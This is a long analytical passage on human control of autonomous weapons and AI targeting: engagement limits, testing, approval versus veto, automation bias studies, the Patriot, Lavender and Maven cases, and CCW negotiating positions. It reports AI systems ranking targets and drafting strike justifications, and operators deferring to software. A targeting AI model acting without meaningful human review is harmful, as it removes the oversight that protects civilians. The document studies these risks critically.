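A limit on the number of engagements restricts how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake. If it mistakes a particular model of bus for a target, a limit of two strikes means that it destroys two buses rather than a whole convoy. Norway's delegate wanted the Geneva text to mention such a limit, after which a person would have to reauthorise the weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if the weapon contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one seeks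 a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself.

The number of strikes also affects the proportionality judgement. If several strikes are part of an attack on one air-defence network, the commander may weigh the harm from each against what it contributes to the whole attack. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander has to weigh the harm from each against the military advantage of that strike alone.

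Most existing autonomous weapons operate where there are no civilians, and the ICRC wants to make this a rule. At sea, a navy can warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay away while a weapon is active. On land, armies have put up fences and warning signs around minefields, with poor results. A 1996 agreement required armies to fence and monitor minefields and limited how long some mines could remain active. A year later, most states decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. This history is a good reason to distrust any plan that depends on civilians staying behind a fence for years, but it gives less reason to distrust a plan that needs an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes.

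A time limit in an order works only if the weapon stops operating when the time runs out. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC would require any autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it if the main mechanism fails. Some existing weapons cancel their mission when conditions fall outside those set in their programming. In the ICRC's view, however, users of weapons with such mechanisms must still take other precautions.

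### A calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of these limits. A commander plans to release a group of loitering munitions against lorry-mounted radars. The area contains 50 civilian lorries that resemble the target, and 30 more arrive each hour. The munitions will search for two hours. On average, they mistake one such lorry in a hundred for a radar.

Expected wrongful engagements = (protected lookalikes present + arrivals per hour × hours) × misrecognition rate

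The expected number of wrongful engagements is (50 + 30 × 2) × 0.01, or 1.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 67 per cent. If she instead picks an area with only 10 of these lorries and limits the search to 20 minutes, with the same arrival rate, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance of at least one to about 18 per cent.

| Plan | Lookalikes exposed | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
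|---|---|---|---|
| 50 present, 2 hours | 110 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 50 present, 20 minutes | 60 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10 present, 2 hours | 70 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 10 present, 20 minutes | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50 present, 2 hours, 0.1% misrecognition | 110 | 0.11 | 10% |

In this example, reducing the area or the time alone has little effect. Cutting the misrecognition rate tenfold does more than both together, but that rate is also the figure the commander is least able to check. Allowing only one strike would not prevent the first mistake. If there were no real radars to use up the strike, the chance of a wrongful engagement would stay at 67 per cent, though the expected number would fall from 1.1 to 0.67.

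The law does not say what chance of a wrongful engagement is acceptable. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack when one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The two-hour plan with 50 lorries would almost certainly fail that test. Lawyers could argue about the 18 per cent plan, but they should also ask how often the commander intends to repeat it, because limits on each activation do not limit the total risk across a campaign. Ten such missions would expose 200 lorries and bring the chance of at least one wrongful engagement to 87 per cent.

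The percentages in the last column assume that errors are independent, so that misreading one lorry makes the weapon no more likely to misread the next. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose the sensor is perfect except in a kind of dust haze that occurs on one mission in a hundred, when it mistakes every lorry for a radar. The expected number of mistaken attacks is still 1.1 per mission if there are enough munitions, but 99 missions out of 100 pass without a mistake, and on the remaining one the weapon attacks all 110 lorries. A limit on the number of engagements is most valuable when errors cluster in this way.

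Clustering can also make the average misleading. A weapon might always misread one model of lorry and never misread the other 99 models in the test, giving it a misrecognition rate of 1 per cent. If a local dairy uses that model and owns half the lorries in the valley, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 55. The formula also counts each lorry once, although a munition that circles back and assesses the same lorry again may have another chance to misread it.

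### Testing and legal review

The misrecognition rate has to come from tests, and establishing a low rate takes a lot of testing. If a weapon correctly ignores 300 lookalikes in a row, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 1 per cent. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 in a row. Even then, the result applies only to lookalikes and conditions similar to those in the tests. The ICRC has urged governments to keep a requirement to test these weapons in realistic and varied environments. It also points out that weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime because an enemy tries to hack, deceive or obstruct them.

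Testing becomes a form of control when someone can use the results to refuse or restrict a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review every new weapon and decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could, for instance, approve a munition for use at sea but not on farmland.

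Reviewers need to predict how a weapon will behave in normal use. This is difficult if it keeps learning after they approve it, because the weapon used on the battlefield is no longer the one they examined. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again whenever this learning changes how it selects or engages targets. It also calls for a ban on weapons whose effects a user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.

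States conduct these reviews themselves and disagree about what the law requires, so two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. A commander also cannot learn from a review what is present at a given place and time. Boulanin and colleagues insisted that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. A review's findings must also reach the person who uses the weapon.

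### What a commander cannot settle in advance

All these limits depend on assumptions that can stop being true after launch, most obviously the number of civilians. In the safest of the plans with a 1 per cent error rate, 10 lookalikes are present and the search lasts 20 minutes. If shelling in the next town causes an evacuation that sends 600 lookalikes an hour down the road instead of 30, the chance of a wrongful engagement rises from 18 to 88 per cent, even though the area and the time limit have not changed. If the commander could have foreseen the evacuation, she should have allowed for it. If she could not, she may have done nothing wrong, but the limits no longer protect the people on the road.

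Surrender is harder to deal with because it takes only seconds. Suppose the crew of an enemy radar lorry climb down and raise their hands five minutes after launch. The lorry is still military by nature, matches the target profile, and is within the area and the time limit. The munition destroys it and kills men whom a soldier on the spot would have taken prisoner. Restricting the weapon to objects does not protect them, and a shorter time limit only reduces the chance that they will surrender while the munition is overhead.

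An enemy can also exploit the limits. If the munition is set not to attack vehicles with ambulance markings, the enemy may illegally paint those markings on its radar lorries, and the weapon will let them pass. If the designers then make the weapon disregard the markings, real ambulances lose their protection. An enemy could also transmit a military radar signal from a civilian site to draw a strike there. In these cases the misrecognition rate measured in tests is no longer much use, because the enemy is deliberately trying to raise it.

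Boulanin and colleagues concluded that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. Norway's delegate similarly argued that a judgement before activation can sometimes satisfy the law, but that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians may require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

### When tight limits defeat the purpose

The military objection is that a weapon with very tight limits may not be worth launching. A radar crew who know that the munition searches for 20 minutes can switch off their radar until the search ends. A weapon that loiters for hours deters them from switching it back on, which may be all that the attacker's aircraft need. A very small search area causes a similar problem, because the commander has to know roughly where the radar is and may then be able to use an ordinary homing missile instead.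 Shorter missions also mean more launches, which can put her own troops at greater risk.

Governments that make this kind of argument want to keep their discretion. Israel's delegate in Geneva described the measures in the draft as practical tools for particular circumstances, not requirements for every attack. Canada's delegate said they were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC wants every autonomous weapon to have limits of each kind, but accepts that the details will vary. The delegates' objection is a fair one to a universal 20-minute rule, which the ICRC has not asked for.

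The limits also reduce the usefulness of some weapons more than others. They hardly affect a ship-defence gun, whose engagements last seconds, but they greatly restrict a munition that has to search farmland for nine hours. However, commanders are least able to judge strikes in advance when a weapon searches for a long time among civilians. Even if the military need is real, it doesn't make that judgement any easier.

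The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If this commander could use a munition with a data link, which would let an operator call off the strike when the weather lorry appeared, the law might require her to choose it. She would then depend on the operator noticing the lorry in time.

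## Approving or stopping an attack in progress

If the munition over the valley had a data link, an operator could be in the loop, where she approves its attack, or on the loop, where she can veto it. She may see the same video for the same length of time in both cases. But if she does nothing, the munition keeps circling if it needs her approval and attacks if she has only a veto.

| | Approval before firing | Veto over an attack |
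|---|---|---|
| See | The target, its surroundings and the age of the picture | The same, and the time left before the weapon fires |
| Understand | Why the software proposed this target, and what it tends to get wrong | The same, and whether the weapon can still stop |
| Decide | Whether there is good enough reason to attack | Whether there is good enough reason to interrupt |
| Transmit | A command to fire | A command to stop, in time to take effect |
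| If an enemy jams the link | The weapon does not fire | The weapon fires, unless its designers made it stop when it loses contact |

An operator who cannot tell whether an antenna belongs to an army or a weather service has no good reason to approve a strike on it. If she can only veto the strike, the same doubt may not be enough to make her act, because the software has already identified the antenna as a target and she has no definite evidence that it is wrong. Her commanders could order her to stop any attack she is unsure about, but she would still have to realise she was unsure before the weapon fired.

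### When the link fails

If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a weapon that needs approval to attack becomes useless, while a weapon that attacks unless the operator vetoes it can continue without anyone being able to intervene. The only remaining protection is then the limits set before launch.

Partial failures of the communications link are harder to notice than a complete loss. If the video arrives but commands do not get through, the operator can see a weather lorry on her screen and press the abort button without effect. If the video has frozen, she may approve a strike on a road as it looked half a minute ago. So the weapon has to confirm each command it receives, and her screen has to show how old the picture is.

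Designers can make a weapon call off its attack whenever it loses contact with its operator, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link. How much this matters depends on what the weapon is for. If a loitering munition breaks off its attack on a radar, the radar can be attacked another day. If a ship's gun stops firing, the ship may be lost, but the gun's operator can sit on board and control it by cable, which is much harder to jam. The weapons most exposed to jamming are therefore mostly those for which stopping does the least harm.

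### Twelve seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 1,000 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. If an interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it, the ship has to fire within 12 seconds.

Time for the person = detection distance ÷ missile speed − interceptor time

The operator has only part of those 12 seconds to decide. If the software takes 3 seconds to track and classify the missile, and she takes 2 to find the alert and press a button, she has 7 seconds to think. If four missiles arrive together, she has less than 2 seconds for each. If the radar detects a single missile at 10 kilometres, the total time falls from 12 seconds to 2, which is less than the 3 seconds the software needs.

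A veto gives her no more time than an approval rule does. If the weapon waits until the last moment before firing, she has the same 12 seconds to stop it, and if it fires as soon as it has classified the target, she has almost none. But if she is still deciding when the time runs out, the missile hits the ship under an approval rule, while the interceptor launches under a veto. This is a good reason to prefer a veto when the incoming object really is a missile.

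### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that they had misidentified. Fox News reported that one was American and one British, and that three crew members died. In another incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar tracked his aircraft.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning from a mission. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the battery had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile. That is five times as long as in the ship example. The American military's inquiry found that the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. Investigators concluded that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement,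 according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

If the crew followed the procedures and still killed two allies, the procedures deserve most of the attention. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries were badly connected to other air-defence systems, so a crew could be "very much alone", and in some cases even the link to battalion headquarters was weak. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had been trained to trust the software.

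The board thought that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The loss of two friendly aircraft is an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but those aircraft were two of the eleven targets in the board's account, or 18 per cent. An operator who knows only that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile will trust it far too much when deciding whether to fire.

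The operator's screen may not give her enough information to question the software's conclusion. MIT Technology Review described a Patriot control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The operator also needs to know how strong the evidence for each conclusion is. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

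Patriot can operate as an autonomous weapon in its automatic mode, but the inquiry into the Tornado shootdown treated firing as the crew's decision. The shootdown is therefore a better example of weak human control than of a machine acting alone.

Routinely distrusting the machine is also unsafe. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

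### How people treat a machine's advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is trusting a machine less than its reliability warrants, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round.

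In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. It was often reasonable to listen to someone else, because the average participant got only 2.65 answers out of 5 right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

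Kahn and her co-authors dealt with this problem by counting errors. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
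|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most relevant to weapons because it gives the chance that bad advice will change someone's mind, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. Even among the cadets, that chance is about one in twelve. The last row is less alarming than it looks because Kahn and colleagues could not separate people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

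The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training is a plausible explanation for the difference between the groups, but the study cannot establish it because the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years later than the public, and scored 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent.

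Both experiments resemble approval more than a veto. Participants did not have to interrupt a machine that was already attacking, notice a problem it had failed to report, or supervise a swarm of drones, so good results on this task are weak evidence of how well a veto would work. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, a useful safeguard that many real operators lack.

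### Eighty-six seconds a target

Reviewers can run out of time even when no missile is approaching. A single reviewer who receives 1,000 proposed targets a day and works an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. Unlike the missile's flight time, this limit depends on how many reviewers an army employs. The table shows how many it would need if they worked eight-hour shifts without a break.

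| Time spent on each target | 300 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 | 500 |
| 1 hour | 38 | 125 | 3,000 |

The highest rate is a reported goal. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the *Guardian*, said journalists had found that the American military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If each decision needed ten minutes of a person's attention, about 167 people would have to be reviewing targets at any given time, and there would be a strong temptation to spend only 20 seconds on each target.

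An operator in charge of a swarm can run into both kinds of limit. If 20 munitions each propose a target every five minutes, she has an average of 15 seconds for each proposal. When several arrive together she has less, and a target may move before she gets to it.

### Lavender

The most disputed example of hasty review is the use of Lavender in Gaza. Lavender helps Israeli analysts identify members of armed groups. Like Habsora, it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

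In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Fortune (2024) reported the investigation's further claims that Lavender had given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, that its list had at one point included as many as 37,000 people, and that officers knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

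If 90 per cent accuracy meant that one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 names contained 3,700 mistakes. Checking someone's sex would not have caught a man listed by mistake. Reviews could have lasted longer than 20 seconds even with a list that long, since a hundred analysts could have spent ten minutes on every name in about eight working days.

The Israeli military denies that it worked this way. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for an attack. It says an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike before deciding whether to attack.

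Both accounts could be accurate, because the IDF is describing what its procedures require and Abraham's sources described what they did. An analyst can complete a compulsory check in 20 seconds. The IDF could settle much of the argument by publishing how long reviews take and how many suggestions analysts reject, but its statement gives neither figure.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, more attentive analysts would have made less difference, because commanders had decided to tolerate mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes the reports of rushed review more seriously, and suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets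 and analyst fatigue.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States relied heavily on decision-support systems when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A justification drafted by the same system that ranked the target does not give a reviewer an independent check.

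*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. After three weeks the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a think-tank estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). At 500 targets a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have less than a minute for each target, and ten reviewers dividing the work would have nearly ten minutes.

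Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reported a claim by Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes Maven, that one person had planned twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had planned in six months before the 2003 Iraq war. He put the earlier total at about 1,000 targets. If he is right, and that person worked 12 hours every day, they spent about five minutes on each of the 2,000 targets. Before the 2003 war, 50 people working ordinary weeks would have had about 50 hours for each target. Sankar was praising his company's product, so his figures may overstate its benefits, but they do not suggest that people used the time saved to examine targets more closely.

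On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, based on officials who asked not to be named. The site was still on file as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

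The outdated record went into Maven, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours. Some staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school.

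In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials told Albergotti (2026) that the people who had compiled the target lists over many years were to blame. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

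These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People put the wrong information into the system, and other people seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was right. The second error is a form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test. Nobody has shown that Maven by itself mistook the school for a military building, and the missiles were not autonomous weapons that chose their own target.

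Requiring final approval would probably not have saved the school if the approver had seen only the file. Seeing a recent satellite image might have, because one from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The function could catch errors like the one in Minab, but staff might also rely even more on the software to catch them.

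In October 2026 Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report on the Iran school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the evidence is public, nobody outside the investigation can judge how much the haste, the staff cuts and the software each contributed to the strike.

There is also little public evidence that such systems spare civilians. The IDF told the *Washington Post* that its tools had reduced collateral damage (statement reprinted in the *NZ Herald*). But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm.

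### Making refusal possible

Training is worthwhile, but the West Point results are too weak to justify relying on it. Training should include cases where the software is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore need the most practice at catching mistakes when a weapon's software is consistently accurate.

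Displays can help if they show why the software might be wrong. A label reading "90 per cent" is some help, since the cadets responded to information about reliability, but an overall accuracy rate can mislead, as the Patriot figures show. An operator needs to know how often this kind of alert has been wrong in similar conditions. She also needs information that the software did not produce, such as a current image or a schedule of friendly flights. Too much information would leave her too little time to think.

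The most direct way to prevent rushed review is to limit the pace of targeting. A commander could decide how many minutes of review each target needs, count the available reviewers, and let the software propose only as many targets as they can handle. Some targets would escape, so the military would lose some advantage. However, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory in Iran. If he is right, the lost advantage may be smaller than it appears.

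Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and commanders can check whether they use it. If one in ten proposed targets is wrong, a reviewer who approves 100 in a row has almost certainly approved some mistakes, because the chance that all 100 are correct is about 1 in 38,000. Commanders could also insert a few false targets to see whether anyone rejects them. But reviewers will probably keep approving targets if they expect to be punished for letting an enemy escape and not for approving a mistaken strike.

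An operator who has two seconds to respond to a fast missile that the radar detected late cannot veto the attack. Any useful control has to come from limits set in advance and from the decision to switch the weapon on. But this problem affects less of air defence than people sometimes suggest. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, which leaves the operator more than six minutes after allowing 8 seconds for the interceptor. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second over the same distance leaves 72 seconds.

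A defence system could therefore fire automatically at the fastest objects and wait for human approval before firing at the rest. The rule would have to use an object's measured speed rather than the software's classification, because the Patriot system had classified the friendly aircraft it shot down as missiles. Crews could also reserve the automatic mode for heavy attacks. Crews in Iraq had nine ballistic missiles to engage in 30 days, so they would seldom have needed it.

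## What governments require of human control

Armed forces largely decide for themselves how long someone reviews each target and when a weapon may fire without approval. Governments have set some minimum requirements, but they have found it easier to agree that people must exercise judgement than to specify when they must do so.

### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix a level. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and that judgement over the use of force need not mean manual control. A commander who sends a loitering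 munition into an area she has checked can therefore comply without approving any particular strike.

The directive is more exact about testing and limits. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. This rule would not have saved the driver of the weather lorry, because the munition struck within its set area and three-hour limit.

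Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, with a third official. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vessels, vehicles or bases against very fast or massed attacks
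- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against objects

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those that attack objects, so the Phalanx gun would be exempt but a sentry gun that fires at people would need approval. The directive does not ban the sentry gun, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

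The Pentagon's directive specifies who must approve a new weapon more clearly than how much control its users must have. It is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon only to notify Congress within 30 days of a change.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon used in the Maven targeting system, disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use.

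On 26 February a Pentagon spokesman said that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Later that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's demand to drop the limit because he thought current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then went to court.

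If both sides meant what they said, they mostly agreed about which weapons to build in 2026 but disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon reasonably objected to an unelected supplier making military policy. But "any lawful use" would have been a weak substitute for the clause, because no American law forbids fully autonomous weapons and the directive allows them after review. The clause was also a narrow safeguard, since it bound only the users of one company's models and the Pentagon could buy from others.

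### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result to a preparatory meeting whose transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

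An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), was the group's starting point that year. It defines these weapons much as the ICRC does, but adds identifying a target to selecting and engaging one. A weapon does not have to kill anyone to count as lethal, so the definition covers a munition that only destroys radars. It also covers a weapon whose operator has set the parameters of its targets.

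On the last evening, the chair put on record how the group understood the final version. According to the United Nations transcript, whether the text covers a system depends on what the system can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a government could not exempt a Patriot battery that has an automatic mode by promising that its crews normally fire by hand.

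The chair also explained an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves, for example a particular enemy formation. A category of target, from which the weapon selects individual targets, does not qualify. The exception might have applied if the commander in the valley had identified a column of four radar lorries and sent the munition after it. She had instead set it to look for any lorry with a certain radar, so the text would cover the munition.

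This is a sensible distinction, and close to the one that separates the Harpy from an ordinary homing missile. But it doesn't specify how large a formation may be. If an officer could name an entire brigade as the target, software would choose among hundreds of vehicles and the weapon might still not be covered by the text.

### Why the words changed places

The December 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates spent much of the final week on this wording, and the adopted report requires "control and human judgement".

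A year earlier, the chair had asked delegates whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. His draft of July 2026 made clear that constant direct control was not always necessary, but several governments still disliked the phrase.

The United Nations transcript shows that their reasons differed. Israel's delegate said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. He wanted people to be able to exercise judgement through the weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The British delegate argued that control by individual people is only one of the controls that armed forces use, which also include governance throughout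 a weapon's life. In her view, the essential human contribution was judgement in applying the law. Türkiye accepted the text on the last evening and stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase.

Norway was very sceptical of the new order and said the old wording was already a major concession. Its delegate wanted "human" next to "control" because people must be able to impose their judgement on the weapon, not only form it. Pakistan's delegate warned that without "human", "control" might come to include a machine controlling itself. He said that only people set the area, duration and target profile, and only people keep the ability to switch a weapon off. He also thought judgement should come first, since people decide what the law requires before they act on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended that the text attach "human" to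 both "judgement" and "control".

The order alone probably matters less than the sentence that follows it. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft then states that human beings exercise the control. Without that sentence, Pakistan's worry would be serious, because a government could describe an automatic cut-off as control without mentioning the person who set it.

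The ICRC's delegate proposed a way to avoid the dispute, saying that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A ship's crew could meet that requirement with a gun that fires faster than they can react, as long as they have limited what it can hit. The commander in the valley would have had more trouble, because she could not limit the effects to military radars after the weather lorry arrived.

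### Care and capacity

A harder disagreement was over what people must be able to do after they activate a weapon. The chair had proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful.

Governments on both sides objected. Israel thought this might require a human determination for every use, and asked for a condition based only on whether the use would be lawful. Norway thought it implied that a determination before activation was always enough. Pakistan feared that such a determination could replace control, so that a state that made one in good faith would have met its obligation no matter how little it could restrain the weapon afterwards.

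Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to contradict autonomy. He gave the example of air defence, where an attack may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. Norway answered that the Irish wording required people to be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one, not to supervise it constantly.

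Norway's argument is stronger. The law will rarely require a second judgement for a gun that fires for a few seconds at a missile over open sea, so Singapore's example does not weaken that argument. The law is more likely to require one for a munition that circles over farmland for three hours, because people and traffic move during that time.

The United States had suggested that people could give effect to their judgement through measures taken before use. Pakistan's delegate welcomed this, but asked what giving effect would require. If it means only that personnel act with care, he said, then a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". A commander can act with care and still lack the capacity to intervene, like the commander in the valley, who could not stop the strike.

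The group kept working on these paragraphs in informal meetings until the end. According to the chair's summary, the adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise both and which measures help.

### Requirements or suggestions

The measures are largely the same as the limits that armed forces already set before activation. People assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, restrict the types of target and the duration and area of operation, and can deactivate the weapon or rely on it to neutralise itself.

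Another measure stops a weapon from materially changing its own mission unless a person makes or authorises the change. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, because lawful updates may happen within limits that people have already set. Under Israel's version, a munition could extend its own search from three hours to four if the extra hour was lawful, while the chair's version would require a person to authorise the extension. The stricter rule is safer, because the commander chose three hours partly on what she knew about the valley, and the munition cannot check whether what she knew is still true. Türkiye reads the measure as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person has already authorised.

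The ICRC and Israel both said that these measures follow from existing law, not a new standard, but they drew opposite conclusions. The ICRC argued that the law already obliges users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, so every autonomous weapon needs all the measures. Israel argued that control and judgement are possible ways of complying with humanitarian law, not rules in their own right, so commanders may choose whichever measures suit the case. Israel asked for the words "where appropriate" in the opening line.

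Norway's delegate admired the opening the chair wrote because it "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. Pakistan wanted the measures to be mandatory but preferred the chair's ambiguity to a text that called them optional.

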